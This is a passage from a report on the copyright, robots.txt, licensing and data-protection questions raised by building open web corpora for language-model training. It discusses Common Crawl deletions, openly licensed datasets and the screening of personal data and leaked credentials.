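| EU | Allowed for research organisations, and for others unless the owner has opted out | Probably under the same exceptions, though a Munich court disagreed | Outside both mining exceptions; Germany allows sharing within a defined research group |
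| US | Depends on fair use | Fair use in two 2025 rulings, but not in ROSS | Depends on fair use; apparently no ruling on a web corpus |
| UK | Allowed for non-commercial research | Allowed for non-commercial research | Needs the owner's permission |
| Japan | Allowed within limits | Allowed within limits | Possibly allowed within the same limits |

A dataset on a public server is available in countries with different copyright laws, so a builder who relies on the most permissive law may still infringe copyright elsewhere.

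### The data laundering criticism

In *AI Data Laundering* (2022), the technology writer Andy Baio argued that companies let universities and non-profits, which have better legal defences, collect data and then use the results commercially. One of his examples was a Meta video generator trained partly on more than ten million clips that University of Oxford researchers had collected from the stock agency Shutterstock, with the agency's watermark still on them. LAION also fits this pattern. The company Stability AI helped pay for its dataset and also funded Stable Diffusion, a commercially successful image generator trained on that dataset.

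The appeal judges in Hamburg didn't accept companies' access to the dataset as a reason to deny LAION the research exception. According to Hogan Lovells' summary, they reasoned that open release gives everyone, including companies, the same access. The judges also found no evidence that a company had decisive influence over LAION or privileged access to its results. Under German law, a company with both would have ruled out the exception.

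Defenders of open datasets can also argue that releasing them democratises access to data that large companies could collect anyway. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, has a related concern about the Like Company case. *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision could leave Europe renting AI services from foreign multinationals, with the questions of creators' consent and payment still unresolved.

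A university's copyright exception for research doesn't extend to a company that downloads its corpus. The company makes its own copy and needs its own legal basis, which in the EU would normally be Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive. That article allows authors to opt out, so an opt-out can bind the company even if it didn't bind the university.

A company that gets the text from a dataset may never see the opt-out, but LAION's users have to fetch each image from its original site and can check for a refusal there. The criticism is therefore much more serious for corpora like DCAD-2000 and HPLT 3.0 than for LAION, even though LAION made it famous.

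Publishing the text can even weaken the legal position of a company that relies on the dataset. Article 4 covers only "lawfully accessible" works. If the builder had no right to publish an article, a judge might decide that a company that downloaded it from the corpus didn't have lawful access. The company could reply that the article was free to read on the newspaper's own website, and it is unclear which argument would succeed.

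The universities in HPLT could probably have ignored refusals in robots.txt because they were doing research. They applied the refusals to the Internet Archive material anyway, which removed some of the text that companies might have had no right to copy.

### Where law and ethics come apart

A dataset builder can obey the law and still wrong an author. Anyone who read the agency's terms in 2021 could see that it didn't want automated downloads, but the court held its refusal ineffective because software of the time supposedly couldn't interpret it. Requiring refusals to be machine-readable may be sensible for people who process billions of pages and can't read every notice, but it doesn't change what the agency wanted.

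Kneschke also received no payment. The judges attributed this to the legislature's choice, according to heise online's *AI Training*. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* explains that EU lawmakers expected the research exception to do little or no harm to copyright owners, so member states need not provide compensation. The lawmakers passed the directive in 2019, before AI could turn a typed sentence into a usable stock photo. A photographer who has lost customers to image generators could fairly say that the lawmakers' assumption was wrong.

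A small research group can reasonably defend copying web text by arguing that elected lawmakers have weighed the interests of authors and researchers, and that the group has no authority to strike a different balance. This argument doesn't justify publishing full texts in the EU, because the lawmakers' exceptions to copyright don't cover it.

An unlawful release can also be defensible. Suppose a retired teacher wrote stories for her own website in a language with few other texts online. The site vanished in 2015, and nobody can find her or her heirs. Copyright in the EU lasts for 70 years after an author's death, so a dataset builder who publishes the stories without permission probably infringes it. But the teacher wanted people to read them, and she loses no income. A builder who has searched for her, credits her and will remove the stories if her family objects shows her more respect than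 the law required LAION to show Kneschke.

This defence fits only some documents, and the builder has to know which ones. If a newspaper still exists, for example, the builder can write to its editor. The website that hosts the files and the students who download them may also be infringing copyright, and a notice like LINDAT's would at least warn them.

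## Honouring refusals and using only openly licensed text

A builder who wants to depend less on uncertain copyright exceptions can leave out websites that refuse crawlers, or can keep only text that is in the public domain or under an open licence. Both options make the dataset smaller, but the second removes far more text.

### How robots.txt works

Websites refuse crawlers mainly through robots.txt, a plain text file at a fixed address on the site. A short one might read:

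```
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /forum/
```

CCBot is Common Crawl's crawler, and the single slash stands for the whole site, so Common Crawl may not fetch anything. The asterisk stands for every crawler that the file doesn't name, and those may fetch everything except the forum. If a site has no robots.txt, crawlers treat all of it as open to fetching. The file can't block a crawler, so it works only if the crawler's operator obeys it.

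Crawlers check a site's robots.txt file when they visit. If Common Crawl fetched a page in 2015 and the site's owner refuses its crawler, CCBot, today, Common Crawl stops fetching new pages, but the 2015 copy stays in the archive and in every dataset made from it. Many refusals came after pages had already been collected. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, looked up old robots.txt files of large sites that now refuse AI crawlers. A few had blocked ByteDance's crawler as early as 2021, but OpenAI's crawler began to appear in the files only in mid-2023.

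For the Internet Archive crawls in HPLT 3.0, Oepen and colleagues dropped every page that any version of a site's robots.txt closed to crawlers. Because each crawl typically lasted several years, this catches some of the later changes to robots.txt.

Suppose such a crawl ran from 2014 to 2016 and covered a local newspaper's website. The newspaper allowed everything at first. In 2015 it closed its forum to crawlers, and in 2016 it reopened the forum but closed its letters page. In 2023 it refused AI crawlers everywhere. The crawler fetched these three pages in 2014:

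| Page | Rules on the day of the crawl | All rules from 2014 to 2016 combined (HPLT) | Rules in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News article | Keep | Keep | Drop |
| Forum thread | Keep | Drop | Drop |
| Reader's letter | Keep | Drop | Drop |

HPLT's method is cautious, since it drops the forum thread even though the newspaper later reopened the forum. But it misses the 2023 refusal, which came after the crawl ended. Oepen and colleagues describe the method only for the Internet Archive material. For the Common Crawl pages, they seem to rely on Common Crawl having obeyed each site's rules at the time of crawling.

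### Applying today's refusals to old crawls

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes an open language model from Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, whose training data was filtered using the rule in the last column. The developers ranked websites by how much text they contribute to FineWeb and FineWeb2, then took the top million English sites and the top million others. They downloaded each site's robots.txt as it stood in January 2025 and, if it refused AI crawlers, removed the blocked text from all the crawls back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the rest from the training data.

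Apertus's developers treated a site's text as usable if they couldn't reach a robots.txt file for the site. If the newspaper in the example had closed down in 2019, all three of its pages would stay in Apertus's training data, including the two that HPLT drops. A dataset builder could combine the two methods by dropping a page if the site refused during the crawl or refuses now.

Ranking sites by size also makes those in widely spoken languages more likely to be checked. A village website in a language with few speakers is unlikely to be among the top million, so its robots.txt was probably not read. This may partly explain why the loss was smaller outside English, although English-language publishers may also refuse more often.

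Hernández-Cano and colleagues published their filtering tools, so anyone with a list of web addresses can repeat the filtering. Most documents in DCAD-2000 should have a web address because they come from Common Crawl, directly or through FineWeb2. Shen and colleagues don't describe a check for later refusals in their build steps, but they could still add one.

Builders also have to decide how broadly to interpret a refusal. Fan and colleagues checked each site's rules for all crawlers and for eleven named ones, including those of Apple, Google, Huawei and Common Crawl. A site owner who blocks only OpenAI may object to that company or to AI training in general, and builders can't tell which from the site's robots.txt. If they plan to release the text to everyone, including OpenAI, it is safer to treat any such block as a general refusal.

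### What refusals cost in model performance

Fan and colleagues measured the effect of honouring refusals by training pairs of models that differed only in their data. They removed the sites that refused crawlers in January 2025 from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational English pages from FineWeb, which left 8% fewer tokens. They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each version.

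On ten standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5% and the one trained with refusals honoured averaged 42.8%. The small advantage comes from a single test, Winogrande, in which a model must work out what a pronoun refers to. Without that test, the model trained on everything scores slightly higher, at 41.4% against 41.1%. These results suggest that honouring refusals made no measurable difference to general ability.

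News publishers often argue that their articles are especially valuable for training. To test this, Fan and colleagues also removed 1,158 news sites, whether or not they had refused. The corpus lost another 4% of its tokens, and the average was 42.6%. This result weakens the claim that open models can't do without the newspapers that refuse. It doesn't mean that journalism is worthless to model builders, since much of what newspapers report also appears on other sites.

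Medicine was the main exception. The team took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and trained it on 100 billion more, both with and without text from medical sites that refuse crawlers, such as WebMD and Healthline. The refused text raised the model's score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on questions about health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. In a shorter training run, adding the medical text slightly lowered the biomedical research score. The benefit is modest, but it gives builders of medical models a reason to ask those publishers for a licence.

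The experiments were limited to small models and English text. Larger models absorb more from rare documents. In a language whose text comes mainly from three websites, one refusal could remove a third of it, and there might be no other site with the same information. Refusals are becoming more common. Southern cites a check of 100 news sites by the company BuzzStream, in which 79% blocked at least one AI training crawler, so a builder who repeats the filtering today will probably lose more than 8%.

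### What a refusal doesn't reach

A robots.txt file applies only to its own website, so a text may still be collected from other sites that have copied it. In the unfiltered corpus, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 words with a page from the New York Times. Removing sites that refuse crawling lowered this only to 0.267%. Fan and colleagues found that much of the remaining overlap came from republished articles, for example on blogs that don't block any crawlers.

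A builder could also search for these copies and delete them, but that might remove too much. For example, Medical Xpress, a news site that refuses crawlers, and an education site for doctors both carried a Stanford University report about a blood test for chronic fatigue syndrome. Deleting every copy of text that appears on Medical Xpress would also remove Stanford's own announcement, which the university presumably wanted people to read. It seems reasonable to delete a copy only when the refusing site clearly wrote the original.

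The person who writes a site's robots.txt is often not the person who wrote its text. Someone who describes her illness in a support forum can't edit the forum's file. If the forum's owner allows crawlers, her post goes into the dataset, and if the owner refuses them, the dataset loses posts by people who wouldn't have minded being included. A refusal is good evidence of what a newspaper wants, because the newspaper usually controls both its website and its articles, but it is much weaker evidence of what forum users want.

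Refusals can also harm projects that have little to do with AI. Karl Bode reported at Techdirt in June 2026 that about 340 local news outlets in the US were limiting the Internet Archive's access to their stories, which will leave historians with fewer sources. Larger publishers had limited access earlier that year because they feared that AI companies would take training data from the Archive's collections. Dataset builders who publish archived text for AI training give publishers another reason to block archives, which is a good argument for honouring refusals before publishers start blocking.

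### The dispute over Common Crawl

Most derived datasets depend on Common Crawl to have respected refusals. Since *The Atlantic* published an investigation in November 2025, publishers have questioned whether it did. According to Slashdot's *Common Crawl Criticized for 'Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers'*, the magazine accused Common Crawl of opening a back door to paywalled articles and apparently lying to publishers about it.

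PPC Land's *News publishers target Common Crawl the AI training data backdoor* explains how the paywalled articles got into Common Crawl's archive. On some news sites, code in the reader's browser checks for a subscription and hides the article from anyone without one. Common Crawl's crawler never runs that code, so it can save the full text.

Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, replied on the day the investigation appeared with *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025), which denied that the crawler goes behind paywalls, logs in to websites or uses any method to evade restrictions. The two accounts differ mainly over what counts as going behind a paywall. The crawler takes only what the site sends it, but the publisher plainly meant to charge for the article, and Common Crawl has known this at least since the investigation.

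The argument about deletion is more serious for dataset builders. The *New York Times* asked Common Crawl to remove its articles in July 2023, and in November a spokesperson said Common Crawl had complied. PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* reports that *The Atlantic* later found many of the articles still in the archive. The magazine also found that the archive's content files showed no changes since 2016. Publishers who searched Common Crawl's public index could see "no captures" for pages that were still in the files.

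Skrenta largely confirmed this. He wrote that Common Crawl can't edit its archive files after publication "without breaking their integrity". Instead, it leaves the addresses out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools. He called this standard practice in web archiving and said that an empty search result reflects how the index works, not an attempt to deceive.

Hiding a page from the index does little to keep it out of training data, because builders of large corpora normally process whole archive files, which still contain the hidden pages. Common Crawl reserves the right in its terms of use to remove any crawled content at any time, and it could write new files without the refused pages. Doing so would mean reworking petabytes of data and would make older research based on the original files harder to repeat.

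On the same day as Skrenta's reply, the Dutch anti-piracy group BREIN announced that Common Crawl was removing more than two million Dutch news articles at its request. Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands* describes this as removal from the database, so that AI companies could no longer train on the articles. That is hard to reconcile with files that nobody can edit. Common Crawl may have made an exception, or "removing" may mean only that it hid the articles and stopped collecting new ones.

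### The opt-out registry and the publishers' letters

In September 2025, Common Crawl opened an opt-out registry listing the legal requests it receives. Common Crawl (2025) explained that many users of its data didn't know about these requests and that it wanted to alert them. Tobitt reported that by June 2026 the registry listed the BBC, the *Financial Times*, *Le Monde*, Reuters and many others, and that a single entry from the News Media Alliance, an American trade group, covered more than 900 news sites.

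In *Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes* (2026), a letter to Skrenta dated 29 April, the News Media Alliance thanked Common Crawl for respecting robots.txt but objected that the old articles were still available. It reported that some members had asked for removal more than two and a half years earlier. The trade group also complained that the registry is one of 27 items at the bottom of the home page and doesn't tell anyone not to use the listed sites. It asked Common Crawl to delete articles quickly on request and to prohibit AI uses of the archive.

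Digital Content Next went further in a cease-and-desist letter sent by early June. Its lawyers argued that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime", meaning that Common Crawl should ask before copying rather than expect publishers to object. They were also examining whether Common Crawl had misled publishers. They alleged that in some cases it had confirmed it was following publishers' instructions, and said only much later that the cost of solving technical problems had prevented it from doing so.

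Skrenta declined to comment on that letter. He had told *The Atlantic* that publishers who didn't want their content on the internet shouldn't have put it there, which is the "already public" argument again.

The two sides are not much closer to agreement. In *Q2 2026 Update*, Skrenta (2026) wrote that Common Crawl was still developing the registry and helping to write standards for expressing preferences. Monthly crawls continued at least until August 2026, when Common Crawl released another 2.14 billion pages. It's not clear whether Digital Content Next has taken the matter further. For now, a publisher can keep new articles out of the archive but can't count on getting old ones deleted.

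### What a derived dataset owes when its source is told to delete

BREIN wrote to Common Crawl about the Dutch articles, but even a complete deletion there would not affect FineWeb2, HPLT 3.0 or DCAD-2000, because each has its own copy of the text. Many of the articles are presumably in all three datasets, so the publishers would have to find every derived dataset and write to each team.

The registry is public, and its stated purpose is to inform people who use Common Crawl's data. A builder who has read it knows that the BBC doesn't want its articles in the archive, and has little reason to think the BBC would welcome them in a dataset made from it. The builder could fairly answer that a request to somebody else creates no duty, and that a trade group's letter is not a court ruling, but would still know what the BBC wants.

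The builders of a derived training corpus have a stronger duty to honour refusals than Common Crawl does. Common Crawl can defend keeping pages that publishers want removed because it is also an archive, and a record of the web in 2015 is less useful to historians if publishers can edit it later. A training corpus is not such a record, because its builders have already removed images, menus, duplicates and most of the original pages. They already drop documents for having too few punctuation marks, so they can also drop them at a publisher's request.

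Before each release, including new versions of existing datasets, builders should at least check the registry, leave out the listed sites and state which version of the registry they used. Removing text from copies that people have already downloaded is much harder.

This takes some judgement, because site names don't always match. In its April letter, the News Media Alliance asked Common Crawl to add allrecipes.com to the registry. The crème brûlée recipe that Hugging Face uses to illustrate FineWeb came from allrecipes.co.uk. A program that looks for exact matches would keep the recipe, although a person would probably guess that both sites belong to the same brand.

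The registry also favours those who can afford lawyers or belong to a trade association. A retired teacher with a website of stories is unlikely to know that Common Crawl exists. Honouring the registry is still better than ignoring all refusals, but it mainly reflects the wishes of large publishers, many of them American. Dataset builders should make it just as easy for people like the teacher to refuse.

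### Keeping only openly licensed text

Refusals put the burden on people who object. A corpus of open text reverses this, because the builder includes a work only if its copyright has expired or its owner has given everyone permission. Three recent projects have tried it on a large scale:

| | Common Corpus | Common Pile | German Commons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 2 trillion tokens | 8 terabytes | 154 billion tokens |
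| Main contents | Old books and newspapers, government documents, science, code | Code, patents, research papers, books, some web pages | Old newspapers and books, law, politics, science |
| Languages | Many, with English and French the largest | Mostly English | German |
| Licence check | Licence recorded for each document, largely from the source's own records | Sources chosen one by one, with manual checks of websites and video channels | Only collections whose publishers state a licence at least as open as CC BY-SA |

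The French company Pleias led Common Corpus, EleutherAI and partners built the Common Pile, and Lukas Gienapp and colleagues released German Commons in 2025. All three datasets exclude works under non-commercial or no-derivatives licences, which are too restrictive to count as open.

The Common Pile team has provided the clearest evidence of how well models trained on openly licensed text can perform. It trained two versions of Comma, a model with 7 billion parameters, on one and two trillion tokens. They performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of the same size, which were trained on similar amounts of unlicensed text. Comma did well in school subjects and programming but worse on tests of everyday common sense. This fits its training data, which included many research papers but few of the personal web pages that often explain everyday tasks.

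This is a respectable result, but the first Llama models date from 2023, and later open models of that size are far better. Much of the difference is in the amount of text. Apertus trained on 15 trillion tokens, and HPLT 3.0 has about fifteen times as many tokens as Common Corpus. Pleias also trained models on Common Corpus, but only small ones, with up to a few billion parameters. Gienapp and colleagues didn't report a model trained on German Commons, so its usefulness is harder to judge.

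Allowing only openly licensed text would remove most of a web corpus, far more than honouring refusals does. A university studying how models learn can work within that limit, but a team building a model to compete with commercial ones would find it very hard.

### Which languages disappear

The loss is much worse for small languages than for English. Open text comes largely from libraries that have scanned old books, governments that publish their documents freely and scientists who use open licences. French and German have plenty of text from all three sources. A language that people first wrote down in the 1970s has no books old enough to be out of copyright, and perhaps no government that publishes in it.

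Wikipedia is openly licensed, but it exists in only about 340 languages, far fewer than DCAD-2000 covers. For most of the others, much of the available text is from the Bible. Modern translations are usually under copyright, and publishers that let people share them often forbid changes or commercial use. Many of the children's books in Bloom Library have similar conditions. A strict requirement for open licences would exclude these texts even though their publishers want people to share them.

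For such languages, a builder could relax the rule and include works that anyone may share unchanged for non-commercial purposes, keeping them in separate files with their own terms. This would respect the publishers' wishes and save text that has no replacement. Few English texts under the same terms are worth the extra trouble.

Old text is safe to publish under copyright law, but it isn't suitable for every purpose. Scanning software misreads worn type, and a newspaper from 1890 reflects the spelling and opinions of its time. A German model trained mostly on such papers would contain a good deal of information about the Kaiser but little about present-day matters such as renting a flat.

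### How false licence labels get in

An open corpus is reliable only if its licence labels are correct. The Common Pile paper describes licence laundering, in which somebody republishes a work they don't own under an open licence, as one of the main dangers. The permissive label on Books3 was an extreme case. More often, a user uploads a television programme to YouTube under a Creative Commons licence, or a blogger copies a newspaper article into an openly licensed blog.

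A Creative Commons mark on a web page can mislead even when it was added in good faith, because it may apply only to the photographs, or to the site's own articles but not the readers' comments. The Common Pile team searched Common Crawl for pages with such marks, then checked the thousand sites with the most text by hand. Only 537 had a licence that clearly covered all the text, so a program relying on the marks alone would have accepted 463 sites that did not.

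Dataset builders disagree about how much licence checking is enough. Common Corpus includes transcripts of YouTube videos whose uploaders marked them CC BY. The Common Pile team rejected that collection because of the risk of licence laundering, in which people post others' work under an open licence, and instead selected more than 2,000 channels that publish their own work. This method is more convincing, but it depends on checkers who understand the material, so a team in Toronto could apply it to English channels but would struggle with Tigrinya ones.

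A licence can also permit reuse that a site's host has refused. Fandom hosts thousands of fan encyclopaedias, whose volunteer writers generally publish their text under CC BY-SA. In the April letter, the company asked Common Crawl to add fandom.com and all its subdomains to the opt-out registry. A dataset builder who honours refusals would have to drop these pages despite their open licence.

The writers' licence seems to deserve more weight than Fandom's robots.txt, because the writers produced the text and Fandom hosts it. Fandom can reasonably ask crawlers to stay away to avoid the cost of serving them, but a dataset builder who already has a copy doesn't add to that cost. Creative Commons licences are also irrevocable, whereas a site can change its robots.txt at any time.

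### Newer permission signals

Robots.txt can only allow or refuse a visit. A site can't use it to say that search engines are welcome but AI training isn't, except by naming crawlers one at a time, and new ones keep appearing. Several groups are working on better signals:

- AIPREF, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, is developing a common vocabulary for what may happen to a page after a crawler fetches it.
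- Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which Reddit, Yahoo and other companies backed at its launch in September 2025, lets a site state licence terms and prices that software can read.
- CC signals, which Creative Commons proposed in June 2025, let an owner permit AI use on conditions such as credit or a contribution in return.

Some open-web advocates are wary of this work. Tori Noble warned at Techdirt in June 2026 that some companies were trying to write their business models into internet standards, and pointed out that journalists and researchers also depend on automated access. A signal that only distinguishes paying from non-paying crawlers would treat a university like any other non-payer.

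These signals would help a dataset builder only if they stayed with the text. Text extraction can remove them, as it does copyright notices, and a site may send its terms in a separate file that never enters the dataset. A builder can prevent this loss by storing the signal and the crawl date with each document. Someone training a model years later could then see what the site's owner asked for at the time, and use the web address to check whether the terms have changed.

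## Screening for personal data and harmful content

A website that welcomes crawlers can still contain a leaked password, a stranger's medical history or a page of racial abuse. Builders of web corpora look for such text at several stages, and they miss something at each one:

| Stage | What builders can find | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checking web addresses before extracting the text | Known adult sites | Sites that nobody has listed, and bad pages on ordinary sites |
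| Searching for patterns | Email addresses, phone numbers, passwords | Anything without a fixed format, such as gossip about a neighbour |
| Counting words from a list | Swear words and slurs | Politely worded hatred, and languages without a list |
| Computing statistics for each document | Text that looks unlike the rest | Harmful text that looks like ordinary prose |
| Reading a sample | Anything a reader recognises | Problems too rare to turn up in the sample |

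### Masking, marking and removing personal data

FineWeb masks some personal data by replacing any text that looks like an email address or public IP address with an invented address. It doesn't mask phone numbers because a pattern for them also matches too many other numbers. FineWeb2 uses the same masking.

Most of DCAD-2000 should therefore have masked addresses too, since its text came from these two datasets or went through FineWeb2's code. The exception is the text from MaLA, and none of Shen and colleagues' eight measurements concerns personal data. If a Swahili news article reached DCAD-2000 by three routes, the reporter's address may be masked in two copies but not the third.

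Oepen and colleagues marked personal data in HPLT 3.0 but left it in place. They ran a multilingual tool that detects items such as email addresses and phone numbers, and stored its matches with each document. They expect anyone who trains a model to mask the matches or leave out the documents that contain them. Marking keeps false alarms from damaging the text. But it protects people only if every user acts on the marks, and someone who wants to collect phone numbers can use the same marks to find them.

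A builder can also remove the whole document. This is the safest choice for the people it mentions, but it wastes a long article if the only problem is the editor's email address at the bottom.

Suppose a comment on a village news site gives a sick woman's name, street and diagnosis, and asks people who want to help to contact her brother:

| Detail in the comment | Masking (FineWeb) | Marking (HPLT 3.0) | Removing the document |
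|---|---|---|---|
| Brother's email address | Replaced | Stays, with a mark | Gone |
| Brother's phone number | Stays | Stays, with a mark | Gone |
| Woman's name, street and diagnosis | Stay | Stay, probably without a mark | Gone, but only because of her brother's details |

The woman's diagnosis is the most sensitive part of the comment and the hardest for pattern searches to find. Masking also doesn't make the comment anonymous. The record usually includes the web address, so anyone can look up the original page if it still exists.

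EU regulators adopted new guidelines on anonymisation in July 2026, according to *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC). The guidelines take account of *EDPS v SRB*, a 2025 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that data with the names replaced by codes isn't necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it, because that depends on whether the holder could reasonably identify the people. The ruling is unlikely to help the publisher of an open corpus, because anyone can obtain the data, including those who could identify people in it by searching the web.

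### The CommonPool audit

The most detailed audit of personal data in a large web dataset examined DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image links with captions, taken from Common Crawl snapshots of 2014 to 2022. The researchers who released CommonPool in April 2023 warned that it very probably included sensitive data. They also ran a face detector on the images, and their download program blurs the detected faces unless the user turns this off.

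For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) downloaded a random 0.1% of the dataset (12.8 million samples) in April 2025. They used software to extract text from the images, then searched this text and the captions using keywords and Presidio, Microsoft's tool for detecting personal data. Presidio raised many false alarms, such as treating random digits as account numbers, so the team checked the flagged items by hand before counting them.

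The images included credit cards with security codes, driving licences, passports and birth certificates. One showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and condition. In 22 cases, a caption or image named someone identified as gay, lesbian, bisexual or otherwise queer. Eight of these came from news sites, where the person may well have agreed to an interview but not to any other use of it.

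The team also estimated how many résumés and cover letters the full dataset contains. A keyword search of a sample one-thousandth the size of the dataset returned 3,770 candidates. Of these, 3,634 could still be downloaded, and 805 of those were legible and not obviously fake. The team then looked for each applicant online and kept the 168 documents that shared at least three details, such as a job title or graduation year, with a public profile or news article. This gives an estimate of about 168,000 such documents in the full dataset, with a 95% confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000. Some of the résumés disclosed a disability, the result of a background check, or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

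To test the face blurring, Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's face detector on 100,000 random images. It found faces in 1,445 images where the original detector had found none. The team checked all 1,445 and found that 854 showed real people, while the rest were drawings or mistakes. If the same rate of 0.854% holds across the whole dataset, about 109 million images contain faces that the download program doesn't blur. Most of these faces are small and would be hard to recognise.

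Even when screening successfully detects personal data, publishing where the data is makes it easier to collect. CommonPool's makers published the position of every face they detected so that the download program could blur it, but anyone who wants a collection of faces can use those positions to extract them. HPLT's marks on phone numbers create the same problem.

The audit's figures are probably too low, because the team searched the text mainly in English and counted a résumé only if they could find the person online. The figures also don't apply to DCAD-2000 or HPLT 3.0, which contain no images. But many people publish their résumés as ordinary web pages, and the same crawls can add those pages to a text corpus. Nobody seems to have audited either corpus for personal data in comparable detail.

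### Live passwords in Common Crawl

Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, describes a search of the entire December 2024 Common Crawl release, about 400 terabytes from 2.67 billion pages. Leon works for Truffle Security, which makes TruffleHog, a free scanner that looks for text shaped like passwords or API keys (the codes programs use to log in to online services) and tests whether they work.

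The scan found 11,908 working credentials. They appeared on 2.76 million pages, about one in a thousand, because many were repeated. A single key for WalkScore, a service that rates how walkable a neighbourhood is, appeared 57,029 times. Nearly 1,500 keys were for the email marketing service Mailchimp, and a thief could have used them to send fraudulent emails in a company's name.

A text corpus should have far fewer live keys than this, because the scan covered the raw code of each page. Web developers often leave keys in scripts and forms, which corpus builders discard when they extract the text. But some keys appear in the text itself, for instance when a programmer pastes code into a forum and forgets to remove them.

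Oepen and colleagues ran TruffleHog, which detects leaked passwords and keys, on HPLT's documents and dropped every document it flagged. Removal is sensible here because leaked credentials can do immediate damage and aren't needed to study a language. But the original page and the Common Crawl archive still contain the key, so its owner is safe only after cancelling it. Truffle Security contacted the services whose customers were most affected and helped them cancel or replace several thousand keys. A dataset builder who finds a working key could report it in the same way.

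### What EU data protection law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about identifiable people even if it is already public. Whoever decides why and how to use the information (the "controller") needs a legal basis both to copy it and to publish it. As Hong and colleagues explain, the GDPR directly binds researchers and organisations in the EU that help make or host a dataset. These include most of HPLT's partners and probably DCAD-2000's partners in Munich.

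The most recent guidance on collecting such data is *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. The board adopted a draft on 7 July 2026 and took comments until 30 October. It doesn't seem to have adopted a final version yet.

The draft covers only private organisations and excludes those that collect data purely for others to use and don't intend to train models themselves. It therefore doesn't directly address a university that publishes a corpus, but the university still has to follow the GDPR, and the draft is the best available evidence of how regulators interpret the general rules.

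The EDPB rejects the idea that people consent to scraping by putting information online. It also doesn't treat the absence of a robots.txt file as consent. Since nobody can ask millions of strangers for permission, private organisations usually rely on "legitimate interest", which has three conditions:

1. The controller, or someone else, has a lawful, clearly stated and real interest in using the data.
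2. The use is necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would work equally well.
3. The interests and rights of the people in the data don't outweigh the controller's interest.

A public university would more likely rely on its task of doing research in the public interest, but it would have to show that the use is necessary.

Supporting research on small languages would probably meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet for an open release than for private research, because a builder could often serve researchers through controlled access or by publishing annotations without the text. For the third, the EDPB considers how sensitive the data is, how many people it concerns and what they could reasonably expect. People who wrote in a forum in 2012 could hardly have expected their posts to be used in a training corpus.

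Controllers must normally tell people when they hold their personal data. They don't have to contact everyone if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but they must publish a notice explaining what they collected, from which kinds of sources and why. The EDPB recommends including a searchable list of the web pages and the dates of collection. This should be easy because most web corpora already store each document's address.

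In one of the draft's examples, a developer collects twenty years of forum and social media posts, without direct identifiers, from thousands or millions of people, and doesn't have to write to them all. In the other, the developer does have to write to everyone, because the posts are recent and come from a closed group of 5,000 people, with their names and email addresses. A dataset builder whose text in a small language comes mostly from one local forum may be closer to the second case, even if the full corpus is enormous.

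The EDPB also expects controllers to avoid collecting personal data they don't need. Its suggestions include skipping sites used mainly by children, filtering out phone numbers and similar patterns, and replacing or removing names where feasible. HPLT's marks help its users do some of this, but the consortium is still responsible for its decision to publish the unmasked text. The EDPB normally treats whoever scrapes the data and whoever later trains on it as responsible for their own separate uses.

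Data protection rules are strictest for information about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other subjects, which nobody may use without a special exception. One exception covers information that people have clearly made public about themselves. It might apply to a woman's description of her own illness in an open support forum, but not to a comment about somebody else's diagnosis.

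In *GC and Others* (2019), the Court of Justice held that a search engine has to respect the ban on processing sensitive data only within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities. The EDPB thinks similar reasoning could apply to developers who collect such data by accident when scraping, provided they take measures to prevent both its collection and its dissemination. A company that keeps its training data on its own servers can meet the dissemination requirement fairly easily. The publisher of an open corpus would have to find the sensitive passages before release, because after that anyone can download them.

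Some other laws restrict the use of public information less. California and Oregon exempt much of what people have made public themselves, although Hong and colleagues doubt that the exemptions cover most of a dataset collected indiscriminately. California's law applies only to businesses, while Oregon's now covers many non-profits too. In China, organisations may make reasonable use of personal information that is already public, unless the person refuses.

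### Why unusual text isn't the same as harmful text

Shen and colleagues rely on Isolation Forest, an algorithm that picks out unusual documents, to remove toxic ones too. Two imaginary documents show what can go wrong. The numbers are invented, and the brackets show how many standard deviations each value is from the average:

| Measurement | Average document | Polite essay for expelling a minority | Hymn with a long refrain |
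|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated words | 15% | 14% (−0.2) | 45% (+6.0) |
| Words on the toxic list | 0.2% | 0.2% (0.0) | 0% (−0.5) |
| Perplexity | 600 | 550 (−0.3) | 1,400 (+4.0) |

The method would probably reject the hymn, because its refrain and old-fashioned language make it easy to separate from the rest. It would keep the essay, which is close to average on everything.

Isolation Forest doesn't distinguish good values from bad ones, so it can flag a document as unusual because it has many toxic words or because it is exceptionally well written. Shen and colleagues used the software's default cut-off, which isn't based on harm. They standardised the eight measurements first, but this makes no difference, because rescaling a measurement moves the random split points and the documents together.

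The team tested the method by training a small language model on the cleaned text and measuring its accuracy on tasks such as reading comprehension. In Swahili, the score was 0.08 with uncleaned text, 0.13 with text cleaned using fixed thresholds, and 0.29 with the team's method. This is good evidence that the cleaning removes junk. But these tests don't measure toxicity, so they can't show how many of the roughly 720 million rejected documents (7.69% of the total) were toxic, or how many toxic documents remain in the dataset.

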